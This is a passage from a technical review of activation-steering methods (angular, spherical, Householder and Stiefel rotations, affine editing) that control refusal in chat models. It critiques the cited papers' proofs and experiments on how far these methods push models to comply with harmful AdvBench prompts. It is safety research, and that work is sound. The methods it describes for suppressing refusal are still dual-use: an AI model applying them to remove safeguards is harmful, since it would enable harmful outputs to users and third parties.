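Harmful and harmless prompts tend to have components of opposite sign along the refusal direction, so Vu and Nguyen argue that steering need not rotate all of them. Their adaptive version multiplies the change by a mask m, which is 1 if b₁ · h is positive and 0 otherwise:

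h′ = h + m (‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂) − p)

In the example, Adaptive Angular Steering would rotate the activation with in-plane part (3, 4) to the target angle and leave the one with (−3, 4) unchanged. It is therefore a simple form of conditional steering in which the condition depends on the activation itself.

The mask makes the steering function discontinuous. Suppose two activations have in-plane parts (0.1, 4) and (−0.1, 4), and the target angle is 0. The first moves to about (4, 0) and the second doesn't move, so the distance between them grows from 0.2 to about 5.7. Small errors in the refusal direction could therefore change how the method treats borderline prompts.

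The mask also affects weakening refusal differently from strengthening it. Activations with a positive component come mostly from requests that the model already tends to refuse. For strengthening refusal, steering may be most needed on harmful requests whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts, but the mask excludes those with a negative component. Vu and Nguyen note that users can change the threshold. A lower threshold would include more of these requests, but also more harmless prompts, which could increase over-refusal.

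### Does target-angle rotation change norms?

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) argue that Vu and Nguyen's target-angle formula distorts activation norms and thereby causes garbled output. Their Proposition 1 states that the formula does not preserve norms in general. They replace it with offset rotation and steer only some layers.

The proof considers the case θ = 0, which Dang and Ngo treat as "the identity transformation", so it should leave the activation unchanged. They correctly show that h′ equals h only if the in-plane part already points along b₁. From this they conclude that h′ and h have different norms for all other activations.

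This last step is invalid because two different vectors can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do. The starting assumption is also mistaken, since an angle of 0 in this formula is the vector's final angle, not the amount it rotates.

Pythagoras' theorem shows that the norm does not change. The remainder q is at right angles to the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so

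‖h′‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² (cos² θ + sin² θ) = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

Proposition 1 is therefore false. Dang and Ngo's Proposition 2, that offset rotation preserves norms, is true, and their proof uses the same division into an in-plane part and a remainder. The adaptive mask also preserves norms, because it either applies the target-angle formula or does nothing.

To support their claim, Dang and Ngo also applied both formulas to the same layers of three models, using the same number for the angle. The models gave harmful answers to 68–85% of harmful prompts with offset rotation and 0–3% with the target-angle formula. Dang and Ngo attribute the gap to norms.

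However, the two formulas rotated activations differently in this experiment. If an in-plane part lies at 53 degrees, an offset of 120 degrees takes it to 173 degrees, but a target angle of 120 degrees takes it to 120. Dang and Ngo also used the number that worked best for offset rotation, and there is no reason to expect it to suit the target-angle formula. With that formula, 97 to 98% of replies contained stock refusal phrases. The replies do not seem to have been garbled, because Dang and Ngo observe that one of their safety classifiers tends to flag broken text as unsafe, and it flagged at most 8% of them. The simplest explanation is that the formula rotated the activations to an angle at which the models still refuse. A fair comparison would search for the best angle for each formula separately.

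Target-angle rotation can damage a model's output even though it preserves activation norms. It gives every token's activation the same direction in the steering plane, including those whose original direction there had nothing to do with refusal. If later layers rely on the differences in direction that this removes, replies could become incoherent.

### Turning towards a chosen direction

Other methods rotate each activation part of the way towards a target direction, in the plane that contains both. Let a be the activation scaled to length 1, t the target direction, also of length 1, and Ω the angle between them. Spherical linear interpolation, which *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) credits to Shoemake (1985), moves a fraction s of the way:

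Slerp(a, t, s) = [sin((1 − s)Ω) a + sin(sΩ) t] / sin Ω

A lemma in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the result always has length 1 and lies at an angle of exactly sΩ from a. It also rewrites the formula as

cos(sΩ) a + sin(sΩ) e

where e is the direction in the plane of a and t that is at right angles to a. This is a rotation by sΩ. If t points directly away from a, the formula breaks down, because many equally short arcs lead to t and nothing determines which one to follow.

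*SphereVAD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, compares spherical interpolation with a simpler method, which takes a point on the straight line between a and t and rescales it to length 1. Both methods follow the same arc, but the simpler one moves unevenly, fastest near the middle. If a and t are 120 degrees apart, going a quarter of the way gives a turn of 30 degrees with spherical interpolation and 19 degrees with the simpler method.

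The straight-line method produces the same directions as addition. When t is r̂, the point (1 − s)a + st has the same direction as h + αr̂, with α equal to ‖h‖ s / (1 − s). Spherical interpolation towards the refusal direction therefore reaches only directions that addition with a positive α can also reach. Its advantages are that it keeps the norm fixed and gives a more direct way to choose the angle.

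In *Spherical Steering*, You, Deng and Chen (2026) introduced a method that rotates the activation toward a target direction instead of adding a fixed vector. According to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the target is a difference-in-means direction. A gate compares how well the activation matches the target and the opposite direction, and sets the fraction of the angle to rotate based on the result. The method then restores the activation's original norm.

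Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, had earlier built a rotation out of a reflection. They trained a linear probe to distinguish desirable from undesirable activations and gave it no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. With w as the probe's weight vector, the Householder matrix

H = I − 2wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

reflects an activation to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. If w lies along the first axis, the activation with in-plane part (−3, 4) becomes (3, 4). The reflection preserves the norm, but the mirror image may not be the best destination. A small neural network therefore predicts how far to turn. If γ₁ is the predicted angle and γ₂ is the angle between h and its mirror image Hh, the edited activation is

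h′ = [sin γ₁ Hh + sin(γ₂ − γ₁) h] / sin γ₂

This is spherical interpolation with s = γ₁/γ₂, except that the turn can continue past the mirror image Hh if γ₁ is larger than γ₂. The method edits an activation only if the probe classifies it as undesirable. The mirror image differs from h by a multiple of w, so the rotation takes place in the plane of h and w, the same plane in which addition or ablation along w moves h. Ablation turns the activation to the midpoint of the arc between h and Hh.

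Pham and Nguyen tested the method on truthfulness, bias, ethics and toxicity, but not on refusal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 51.8%. Reflection without the predicted angle reached only 30.1%, so moving activations to the desirable side of the boundary was not enough. A similar network that predicted a vector to add reached 33.7%, which suggests that the gain did not come just from using a trained network.

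But the test format may have inflated the result. In a multiple-choice test, the model assigns a probability to each answer it is given, and the probe had learned to distinguish true from false answers. The method could therefore edit the activations of false answers and leave those of true answers alone. When the model had to write its own answers, the accuracy measure rose only from 38.4% to 42.3%.

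### Rotation in more than two dimensions

Offset rotation belongs to a larger family. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, write it as

M = I + B(Q − I)Bᵀ

B is a matrix whose n columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and Q is an n × n rotation matrix. The formula rotates the part of an activation that lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of B and leaves the rest unchanged. When B has two columns, b₁ and b₂, and Q is R_φ, the formula becomes the offset rotation of Angular Steering.

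Bunin and colleagues prove that M preserves the norm of every vector and that its transpose Mᵀ exactly reverses it. M also takes relatively few numbers to specify. For activations with 3,072 entries, B and Q together have 12,304 entries when n is 4, whereas a general rotation has about 4.7 million adjustable numbers.

Every rotation in three dimensions leaves one axis fixed and turns the plane perpendicular to it, so with n = 3 the formula still describes a rotation in a single plane, as it does with n = 2. In four or more dimensions, a rotation can turn several planes at once, each by its own angle.

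Bunin and colleagues state that every earlier rotation method they know of is the two-dimensional case of their formula. This is true of offset rotation, where B and Q are the same for all activations. Target-angle rotation, spherical interpolation and the Householder method fit the formula only if B or Q can vary between activations.

They also describe attack and defence as inverses: if M weakens refusal, Mᵀ should strengthen it. Mᵀ does restore an activation that M has already rotated. But it turns an unrotated activation in the opposite direction from M, and only an experiment can show how that affects refusal. For example, a 180-degree rotation in one plane is its own inverse, so M and Mᵀ are the same matrix and can't have opposite effects.

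### Why success with rotation does not show curvature

Offset rotation is a linear map. Rotating the sum of two activations gives the sum of the rotated activations, and doubling an activation doubles the result. Successful steering by offset rotation is therefore not evidence of curved structure, even though rotation moves activations along circular arcs. Ablation is also linear, while addition is affine, meaning that it is a linear map plus a constant vector.

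Suppose refusal is as linear as possible, and a model refuses exactly when c₁, the component along b₁, is positive. After an offset rotation by φ, this component becomes

c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ

which is also a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A rotation by 180 degrees changes the component to −c₁ and reverses every decision. Rotation would thus control refusal in a model with no curved structure at all.

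Target-angle rotation and the adaptive mask are nonlinear. For example, rotating to a target angle of 0 turns both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) into (5, 0), and these results add up to (10, 0). The original vectors add up to (0, 8), which becomes (8, 0) instead of the (10, 0) that a linear map would give. Spherical interpolation and the Householder method are also nonlinear, because the plane or the angle depends on the activation.

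Success with a nonlinear method is still weak evidence about the structure of refusal. In the same imaginary model, target-angle rotation to θ sets the component along b₁ to ‖p‖ cos θ. As θ goes around the circle, the component falls from positive to negative and rises again, so the model switches from refusing to answering and back. Vu and Nguyen observed such a cycle in real models, and a single linear readout is enough to explain it.

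A linear rotation could also work if the structure were curved. In the earlier toy example of two opposite arcs on a circle, rotating by 180 degrees moves the harmful arc exactly onto the harmless one. To find evidence of nonlinearity, researchers would need to show that a nonlinear method controls refusal better than the best linear and affine methods without damaging the text more, when each method is tuned separately.

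### Where the origin lies

All these rotations turn activations around the origin, the point where every entry is zero. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that this point has no special meaning for refusal, since typical activations are often far from it.

Their method, affine concept editing, measures the component from a reference point instead, namely the mean activation ν of harmless prompts. With r as the full difference-in-means vector, it computes

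h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + (r̂ · ν) r̂ + α r

The first two terms perform ablation. The third restores the average component of harmless prompts, and the fourth adds a chosen multiple of r. The resulting activation has the average component of harmless prompts when α = 0 and of harmful prompts when α = 1.

Suppose the average components are −6 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, so that r has length 8. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is three quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues brought refusal back by ablating and then adding r, which sets the component to 8, or 6 above the harmful average. The affine method gives −6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1.

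Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models. They wanted a given α to produce the same behaviour whatever the prompt, and the affine method came closer to this than addition, but not all the way. In Llama 3 8B, for example, addition with α = 1 made the model refuse a harmless request, but with α = 0 the model still refused a harmful one, because adding nothing leaves the model unchanged.

The clearest evidence that the reference point matters comes from a model based on RWKV, a recurrent architecture without standard attention. Ablation made this model produce nonsense, while the affine method produced coherent text. This is only one model, but the two methods differ only by a constant vector when α = 0, so the choice of reference point probably explains the difference. The result does not suggest curvature, because affine maps, like linear ones, have none.

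Rotation has the same ambiguity. One can rotate around any point c instead of the origin:

h′ = c + R(h − c) = Rh + (I − R)c

Rotating around a point c is the same as rotating around the origin and then adding a constant vector. It preserves the distance from c but can change the norm. In the running example, turning (3, 4) by 90 degrees around the origin gives (−4, 3). Turning it around the point (2, 4) instead gives (2, 5), and the norm of the full vector rises from 13 to 13.15.

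One reason to rotate around the origin is that RMSNorm places activations on a sphere centred there, and a rotation around any other point would generally move them off that sphere. Another centre may work better, however, if the harmful and harmless activations lie on the same side of the origin. Dang and Ngo partly address this problem by steering only at layers where the means of the two groups have components of opposite sign along the refusal direction, so that the origin lies between them along that direction.

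Even then, zero may not be a good dividing line. If the harmless average is −6 and the harmful average is 2, the midpoint is −2. A harmful prompt with a component of −1 is closer to the harmful average, but the adaptive mask would leave it unchanged. Pham and Nguyen's probe has the same limitation because its boundary must pass through the origin. Moving the boundary to the midpoint might improve classification, but reflecting activations across it would no longer preserve their norms.

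## Experiments with rotation in one plane

Vu and Nguyen tested Angular Steering on six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Llama 3, and Gemma-2-9B. They constructed the steering plane from 512 harmless Alpaca prompts and 416 of the 520 short harmful instructions in AdvBench, and kept the other 104 for testing. The test prompts therefore closely resemble the harmful prompts used to construct the plane, and the results may not hold for other kinds of harmful request.

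For each model, they rotated activations to 36 target angles, 10 degrees apart, all the way around the circle. They did this before every attention and MLP block, using the adaptive mask, which leaves an activation unchanged if its component along the refusal direction is negative. They scored the replies at each angle in three ways:

- Refusal phrases: the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".
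- Harm: the share of replies that a classifier labels harmful. They used two classifiers, one from the HarmBench test suite and LlamaGuard 3.
- Type of reply: a larger model sorted the replies into four types.

### Arcs of refusal and compliance

In all six models, refusal was strongest on one arc of the circle and compliance on the opposite arc. Each effect peaked near the middle of its arc and faded towards the edges. Gemma-2-9B showed the weakest effect. Without steering, the models already used refusal phrases in 79 to 100% of their replies, and HarmBench labelled at most 6% of replies as harmful. The experiment could therefore provide little evidence that rotation can strengthen refusal.

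The four types were direct answers, indirect answers (the model seems unwilling at first but then answers), redirects (it offers something harmless without explicitly agreeing or refusing) and refusals. In five of the six models, refusals were the most common type in the refusal arc. Further around the circle, redirects became more common, and then direct or indirect answers did.

Vu and Nguyen describe this as continuous, fine-grained control. But the average over 104 prompts could change smoothly even if each reply switched abruptly from refusal to compliance at a different angle. The indirect answers and redirects are better evidence of gradual change because they show that individual replies can fall between refusal and compliance.

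One of their examples is weak evidence that the second axis of the plane also matters. Under rotation, Qwen2.5-7B's response to a request to create a hoax website changed from refusal to an indirect answer to compliance, then to a redirect and back to refusal. If only the component along the refusal direction b₁ affected the response, two angles equally far from b₁ on either side would have the same effect. The angles that produced the indirect answer and the redirect are not equally far from b₁, so that component alone could still explain the difference. Comparing mirror-image angles across all 104 prompts would be a better test.

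### Random planes

As a control, Vu and Nguyen repeated the sweep in a plane with two random axes. This had little or no effect on refusal in five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, refusal changed erratically and many replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

The result suggests that the choice of plane matters, but rotation in a random plane also changes the activations much less than rotation in the steering plane. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a random plane typically contains about 2.6% of an activation's length, so even a half turn moves the activation by only about 5% of its length. A stricter control would use a plane that is unrelated to refusal but contains as much of the activations as the steering plane does, such as one built from prompts on two harmless topics.

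In a second control, they kept b₁ and replaced only the second axis with a random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the refusal arc moved. Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to steer, as we would expect if b₁ alone were enough for steering.

The weaker steering in the other models does not prove that b₂ encodes something about refusal, because a random second axis could weaken steering simply by limiting how much rotation can change the component along b₁. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along b₁ and 4 along b₂, so its part in the plane has length 5. Rotation can then give it any component along b₁ between −5 and 5. If a random axis replaces b₂, the component along the second axis is nearly zero, and the range shrinks to about −3 to 3.

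### Benchmarks and incoherent text

Vu and Nguyen also measured accuracy at every angle on six 100-question benchmarks covering subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. Accuracy generally stayed close to its unsteered level around the whole circle, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on every benchmark over about a third of the circle. Vu and Nguyen attribute this loss to other features that share the steering plane, a problem they expect to be worse in small models.

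The mask probably explains part of the high accuracy. Benchmark questions are harmless, so many of their activations should have a negative component along the refusal direction, and the mask leaves these unchanged. Accuracy therefore depends on both how well the mask identifies harmless prompts and how much damage rotation does.

Without the mask, the models with at least 7 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3B models often wrote incoherent text across a wide range of angles. Although the prompts were in English, refusal phrases also appeared in other languages, mainly Chinese in Qwen2.5-3B and various languages in Llama-3.2-3B. With the mask, perplexity was lower and more stable.

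Perplexity also fell below its unsteered level on the compliance arc. Vu and Nguyen measured it with the unsteered model, so the harmful answers were more probable per word under that model than its own refusals. They conclude that safety training hides harmful behaviour without removing it. But the difference could have other causes, such as the length of the responses. Many words in a long answer are easy to predict from earlier ones, whereas the perplexity of a short refusal depends heavily on its first few words.

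### Rotation, addition and the choice of plane

Angular Steering differs from addition both in rotating activations and in using a fixed plane. To compare rotation directly with addition and ablation, Vu and Nguyen applied all three in the plane that contains the activation and the refusal direction. This plane changes with the activation. They steered all layers and tuned the strength of both rotation and addition.

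Rotation and addition had identical harmful-compliance rates on all six models according to HarmBench, ranging from 62.5% in Gemma-2-9B to 87.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. LlamaGuard's scores for the two methods differed on two models, by at most two points. A close match is expected mathematically, since addition and rotation in this plane can turn an activation to the same directions. The experiment provides no evidence that rotation controls refusal better than well-tuned addition.

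Ablation did much worse, with rates between 0 and 39%. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B it did not reduce refusal at all. This conflicts with the results of Arditi and colleagues in models from the same families, but they had chosen each direction by its performance, not by its similarity to the directions at other layers. Ablation may therefore have done poorly here more because of the direction used than because of the operation itself.

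The fixed plane did affect the text. The table shows perplexity over the full circle, with the mask, in both kinds of plane.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean | Fixed plane: highest | Activation-dependent plane: mean | Activation-dependent plane: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
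| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

For every model, peak perplexity was lower in the fixed plane than in the activation-dependent plane. Rotation in the activation-dependent plane also sharply reduced benchmark accuracy, except near 90 degrees. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the fixed plane isolates refusal better, while the activation-dependent plane overlaps with unrelated features.

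A simpler explanation is that the same target angle makes a much larger change in the activation-dependent plane. The activation in the earlier example has components 3 and 4 along the axes of the fixed plane and a remainder of length 12, for a total length of 13. Rotating it to 0 degrees in the fixed plane changes the components to 5 and 0 and leaves the remainder alone, so the activation moves a distance of 4.5. In the activation-dependent plane, the whole activation turns to point along b₁, which moves it a distance of 16.1 and leaves it with a component of 13 and no remainder. Any other activation of length 13 would become identical to it after the same rotation.

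This also explains the exception near 90 degrees. In high-dimensional spaces, most activations are already nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so rotating them to 90 degrees changes them very little.

A fair comparison would match the two planes by their effect on refusal. In the example, turning the activation 9.3 degrees in the activation-dependent plane raises its component along b₁ from 3 to 5, the same increase as in the fixed plane, but moves the activation by only 2.1. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that, in general, if changes in all other directions are equally damaging, the least damaging way to reach a given alignment with a target direction is to turn the activation in the plane that contains both.

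Their experiments also show that rotation in this plane need not make the text incoherent. On four of the six models in the table, spherical interpolation gave average perplexities of 2.2 to 6.6 over a range of strengths. But some of these low perplexities may reflect weak steering, because the method's average success at weakening refusal was only 8% in Qwen2.5-14B and 19% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 52% in the two Llama models.

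The stability of steering in a fixed plane is therefore best understood as a result of the limit on how far rotation can move an activation. This limit is useful in practice because a badly chosen angle does less harm, but it does not show that rotation suits the shape of refusal better than addition does. The results also do not show that keeping the norm fixed matters. The forum post *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* identifies the same gap in earlier work on spherical steering generally.

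### Tests on other models and behaviours

Other researchers found smaller effects when they used Angular Steering as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues report that it preserved benchmark accuracy in Gemma-2-9B but made fewer than 10% of harmful prompts succeed. The perplexity of Gemma-2-9B may have stayed nearly constant in the fixed plane because steering barely changed the text, which would make it weak evidence that the method preserves fluency.

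Bunin and colleagues tested steering in both directions, on three models. They measured the share of replies to harmful prompts that two judge models, LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe:

| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Strengthening refusal | Weakening refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | LlamaGuard 3 | 52% | 47% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Qwen3Guard | 71% | 72% | 88% |
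| Falcon3-7B-Base | LlamaGuard 3 | 73% | 69% | 74% |
| Falcon3-7B-Base | Qwen3Guard | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-EASE | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the six models in the original study, the DeepSeek and Falcon models had plenty of room for stronger refusal. But Angular Steering reduced unsafe replies by at most six points, and one judge found no reduction in the DeepSeek model. Steering in either direction did little damage to accuracy or perplexity. Qwen2.5-1.5B-EASE refused every harmful prompt both with and without steering.

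Despite these weak effects, rotation may still be able to strengthen refusal, since trained rotations in more dimensions reduced unsafe replies much further in the same study. For the DeepSeek model, the comparison also restricted every method to two layers, while Vu and Nguyen steered all layers.

Layer choice may also explain a weak result on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Angular Steering at a single layer improved the result by an average of only 2.2 points. The paper attributes this to giving every activation the same angle, which it says works for a binary behaviour such as refusal but not for one that varies by degree.

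### Steering only some layers

Dang and Ngo hypothesized that steering every layer causes the incoherent text, because early layers don't yet distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Their method, Selective Steering, therefore uses only some layers. With μ_k and ν_k as the harmful and harmless means at layer k, it steers the layer only if

(μ_k · b₁)(ν_k · b₁) < 0

The product is negative when the two means have components of opposite sign along b₁. In Qwen2.5-7B, both means are close to zero in the early layers. In the middle layers, the harmful mean becomes positive and the harmless mean negative, and the gap between them narrows again towards the final layers. About half of a model's layers typically qualify.

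The rule does not measure how well a layer separates the two groups. A layer with means of 5 and 1 fails even though the means are 4 apart, while a layer with means of 0.1 and −0.1 passes.

The method applies offset rotation without a mask at each selected layer. Dang and Ngo tested it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 104 AdvBench prompts. For each method, they chose the angle with the highest harmful-compliance rate on those prompts, so all the rates are somewhat inflated. The table gives these rates, as measured by HarmBench, and the accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems at the same angle. "Plain" is Angular Steering at all layers without the mask, and "masked" is the same method with it.

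| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: masked | Harmful: selective | Maths: unsteered | Maths: plain | Maths: masked | Maths: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 77% | 80% | 43% | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 85% | 86% | 80% | 46% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 78% | 78% | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 39% | 74% | 78% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
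| Qwen2.5-3B | 51% | 70% | 85% | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 88% | 88% | 93% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 74% | 83% | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 67% | 68% | 93% | 0% | 93% | 93% |

The improvement of up to 5.5 times that Dang and Ngo highlight is for Selective Steering over plain rotation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The improvement over masked rotation in that model is 1.9 times. In five of the eight models, Selective Steering and masked rotation are within three percentage points of each other. With 104 prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

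Selective Steering kept accuracy in mathematics within six points of the unsteered level in every model. It has no mask, so it rotates the activations of benchmark questions too. This makes its results better evidence than the masked ones that rotation in this plane, at these layers, leaves unrelated abilities intact.

This is also slightly puzzling, because a rotation that takes harmful prompts away from the refusal direction can take harmless ones towards it. If the model refused whenever the component along b₁ was large enough, we might expect it to refuse many benchmark questions. Perhaps these questions start at angles from which the rotation does not reach the refusal arc, or perhaps refusal requires more than a large component along b₁. The experiments did not measure over-refusal. Measuring it at each angle, along with the positions of the activations before and after rotation, would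 help to decide between these explanations.

Selective Steering also improved coherence. Dang and Ngo flagged angles at which perplexity exceeded 2.0, and found none for Selective Steering but frequent cases for the other two methods in the smaller models. Perplexity can miss some failures because repetitive text is easy to predict, so they also measured the share of repeated four-word sequences, the share of characters from the expected alphabet, and how far a file-compression program could shrink the text.

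Averaged over all angles, 82% of four-word sequences in Gemma-2-2B's output were repeats with plain rotation, 42% with masked rotation and 2% with Selective Steering. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of characters from the expected alphabet was 76% with plain rotation, 87% with masked rotation and almost 100% with Selective Steering. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Selective Steering produced more repetition than masked rotation (11% compared with 6%), and ablation had the least repetition in five of the eight models.

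The two research groups reported conflicting results for Gemma-2-9B. Vu and Nguyen found that the model stayed coherent at every angle under plain rotation. In the later experiments with plain rotation, 99% of the model's four-word sequences were repeats, and it scored zero on every benchmark. The implementations must differ in some important way, and Selective Steering's advantage over plain rotation in this model may depend on that difference.

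The later study's results for addition are not an independent comparison either, because its scores for addition and plain rotation are identical on all eight models, by every measure of harm and refusal. Dang and Ngo's published code describes its addition mode as a special case of plain rotation, which probably explains the match.

### Separating the layer rule from the rotation formula

To test the layer rule, Dang and Ngo applied offset rotation to different sets of layers in three models. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate from HarmBench and, in brackets, the share of replies that contained refusal phrases.

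| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0% (99%) | 0% (98%) | 2% (97%) |
| First half | 0% (99%) | 0% (99%) | 1% (99%) |
| Second half | 4% (95%) | 0% (94%) | 24% (69%) |
| All | 31% (0%) | 55% (1%) | 28% (0%) |
| Means of opposite sign | 74% (0%) | 85% (0%) | 68% (0%) |

The large differences support the idea that layer choice matters. Steering a random half of the layers had almost no effect, even though that half should include about half of the layers that the rule selects. This could be because steering changes only the input to each block and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Any unsteered block would then still receive the original refusal signal and could be affected by it.

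Every row uses the angle that worked best for the opposite-sign layers, which favours the rule, since a different angle might have helped the other sets. The experiment also can't show that the signs are what matters. One way to test this would be to steer the same number of layers, chosen for the largest gap between the two means.

The tuning problem is more serious in the ablation that Dang and Ngo used to support their claim about norms, because they tested both formulas at the angle tuned for offset rotation. The near-zero harmful compliance under target-angle rotation is therefore weak evidence against that formula.

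Their main results show that the formula can work. Masked rotation also uses it and, with its own angle, reached 39% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 70% in Qwen2.5-3B and 67% in Gemma-2-9B, even though it steered all layers.

The runs that steered all layers without a mask allow a closer comparison of the two formulas. Offset rotation reached 31%, 55% and 28% in the same three models, compared with 13%, 51% and 0% for target-angle rotation, even though only the target-angle runs used an angle chosen for steering all layers. Offset rotation may therefore have a real advantage, possibly because it preserves differences between activations within the steering plane.

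Selective Steering also produced two peaks of harmful compliance around the circle in the Gemma models. Dang and Ngo suggest that these models have several refusal directions. A single threshold along one direction would produce only one peak, so the second could be evidence of more complex structure. But a single peak could also look like two if the model produced broken text at angles in the middle of it, because HarmBench would not count that text as harmful compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, repetition varied widely between angles, so this explanation is worth checking first.

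### What refusal phrases and harm judges miss

The peaks in Gemma illustrate how much these experiments depend on their measures. Matching refusal phrases is cheap and easy to reproduce, but Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that it detects only memorized phrases and ignores whether a reply is coherent or harmful. It can fail in several ways:

- It misses refusals in other words. Unsteered Llama-3.2-3B used a refusal phrase in only 79% of replies, yet HarmBench labelled just 1% harmful, so about a fifth of the replies avoided harm without a stock phrase. A list of English phrases would also miss refusals in Chinese.
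- It counts some answers as refusals. An indirect answer may apologize first and then give the harmful information.
- It treats broken text as a lack of refusal. With plain rotation, neither Gemma model used any refusal phrases at the chosen angle, but HarmBench labelled none of the replies harmful.

Judge models assess the content of a reply, but their labels can differ widely. In the comparison of rotation with addition, LlamaGuard labelled 99% of the replies that Gemma-2-9B gave under rotation as harmful, while HarmBench labelled 62.5% as harmful. This gap is larger than the differences in harmful-compliance rate between most of the steering methods.

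Dang and Ngo also used a third classifier, PolyGuard, but found on reading the replies that it flags repetitive or incoherent text as unsafe. For plain rotation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, PolyGuard labelled every reply harmful, while HarmBench labelled 13% harmful and a general-purpose judge model 4%. Someone who looked only at PolyGuard and refusal phrases would wrongly conclude that steering had worked perfectly.

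The same error can make a method for strengthening refusal appear to cause harm. When Bunin and colleagues used Spherical Steering to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-EASE, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose from zero to 43% with LlamaGuard and 81% with Qwen3Guard. Perplexity also rose from 9.5 to 1,008, and they attribute the unsafe labels to degenerate text. In the DeepSeek model, the method apparently cut unsafe replies from 52% to 20%, but perplexity rose to 4,603 and the output no longer consisted of sentences.

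Sorting replies into types avoids some of these problems, but none of Vu and Nguyen's four types covers broken text, so the judge had to assign it to one of them anyway. A fifth type would help, as would human labels for a sample of replies at several angles, which could be used to estimate each judge's errors.

Even if the labels were accurate, ordinary test prompts would miss some risks. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering methods can pass standard checks of their intended effect and side effects and still compromise a model's safety, and that only robustness tests reveal the problem.

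## Experiments on angle, length and number of dimensions

The experiments with a single steering plane did not show whether it matters that rotation keeps an activation's length fixed, or whether two dimensions are enough to control refusal. To answer the first question, researchers need to change an activation's angle and length separately.

### Varying angle and length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva did this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, but not refusal. They computed a difference-in-means direction s for each of four datasets, scaled it to length 1, and steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model.

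Let c be the cosine similarity between an activation h and s, and let v be the part of h at right angles to s, scaled to length 1. Steering can replace c with a chosen alignment γ and multiply the norm by a factor β:

h′ = β ‖h‖ (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

With β = 1, this is target-angle rotation in the plane that contains the activation and s. An alignment of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees from s, and 0.7 to 46 degrees.

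Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva tested which part of the activation carries the concept. They trained linear probes on the full activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. The accuracies of the first two probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points for every model and dataset, while the norm-only probe was 45 to 58% accurate, close to chance. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%.

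Scaling activations to the same length is a weak test in the Llama and Qwen models, where it hardly changes them because norms at the last prompt token typically varied by only 6 to 9% around their mean. Gemma-2-9B is a better test because its norms varied by about 53%. Scaling made almost no difference there either, although Gemma's probes were less accurate overall. These results support the view that these concepts lie mainly in the angle, as one would expect if later blocks receive only the activation's direction.

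The steering experiments compared rotation with a form of addition that chooses α for each token so that its activation reaches the alignment γ. Both methods produce the same direction, but addition can increase the norm. If an activation starts perpendicular to s, addition multiplies its norm by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 for γ = 0.3 and 1.40 for γ = 0.7. At high γ, rotation caused much higher perplexity than addition and a larger loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

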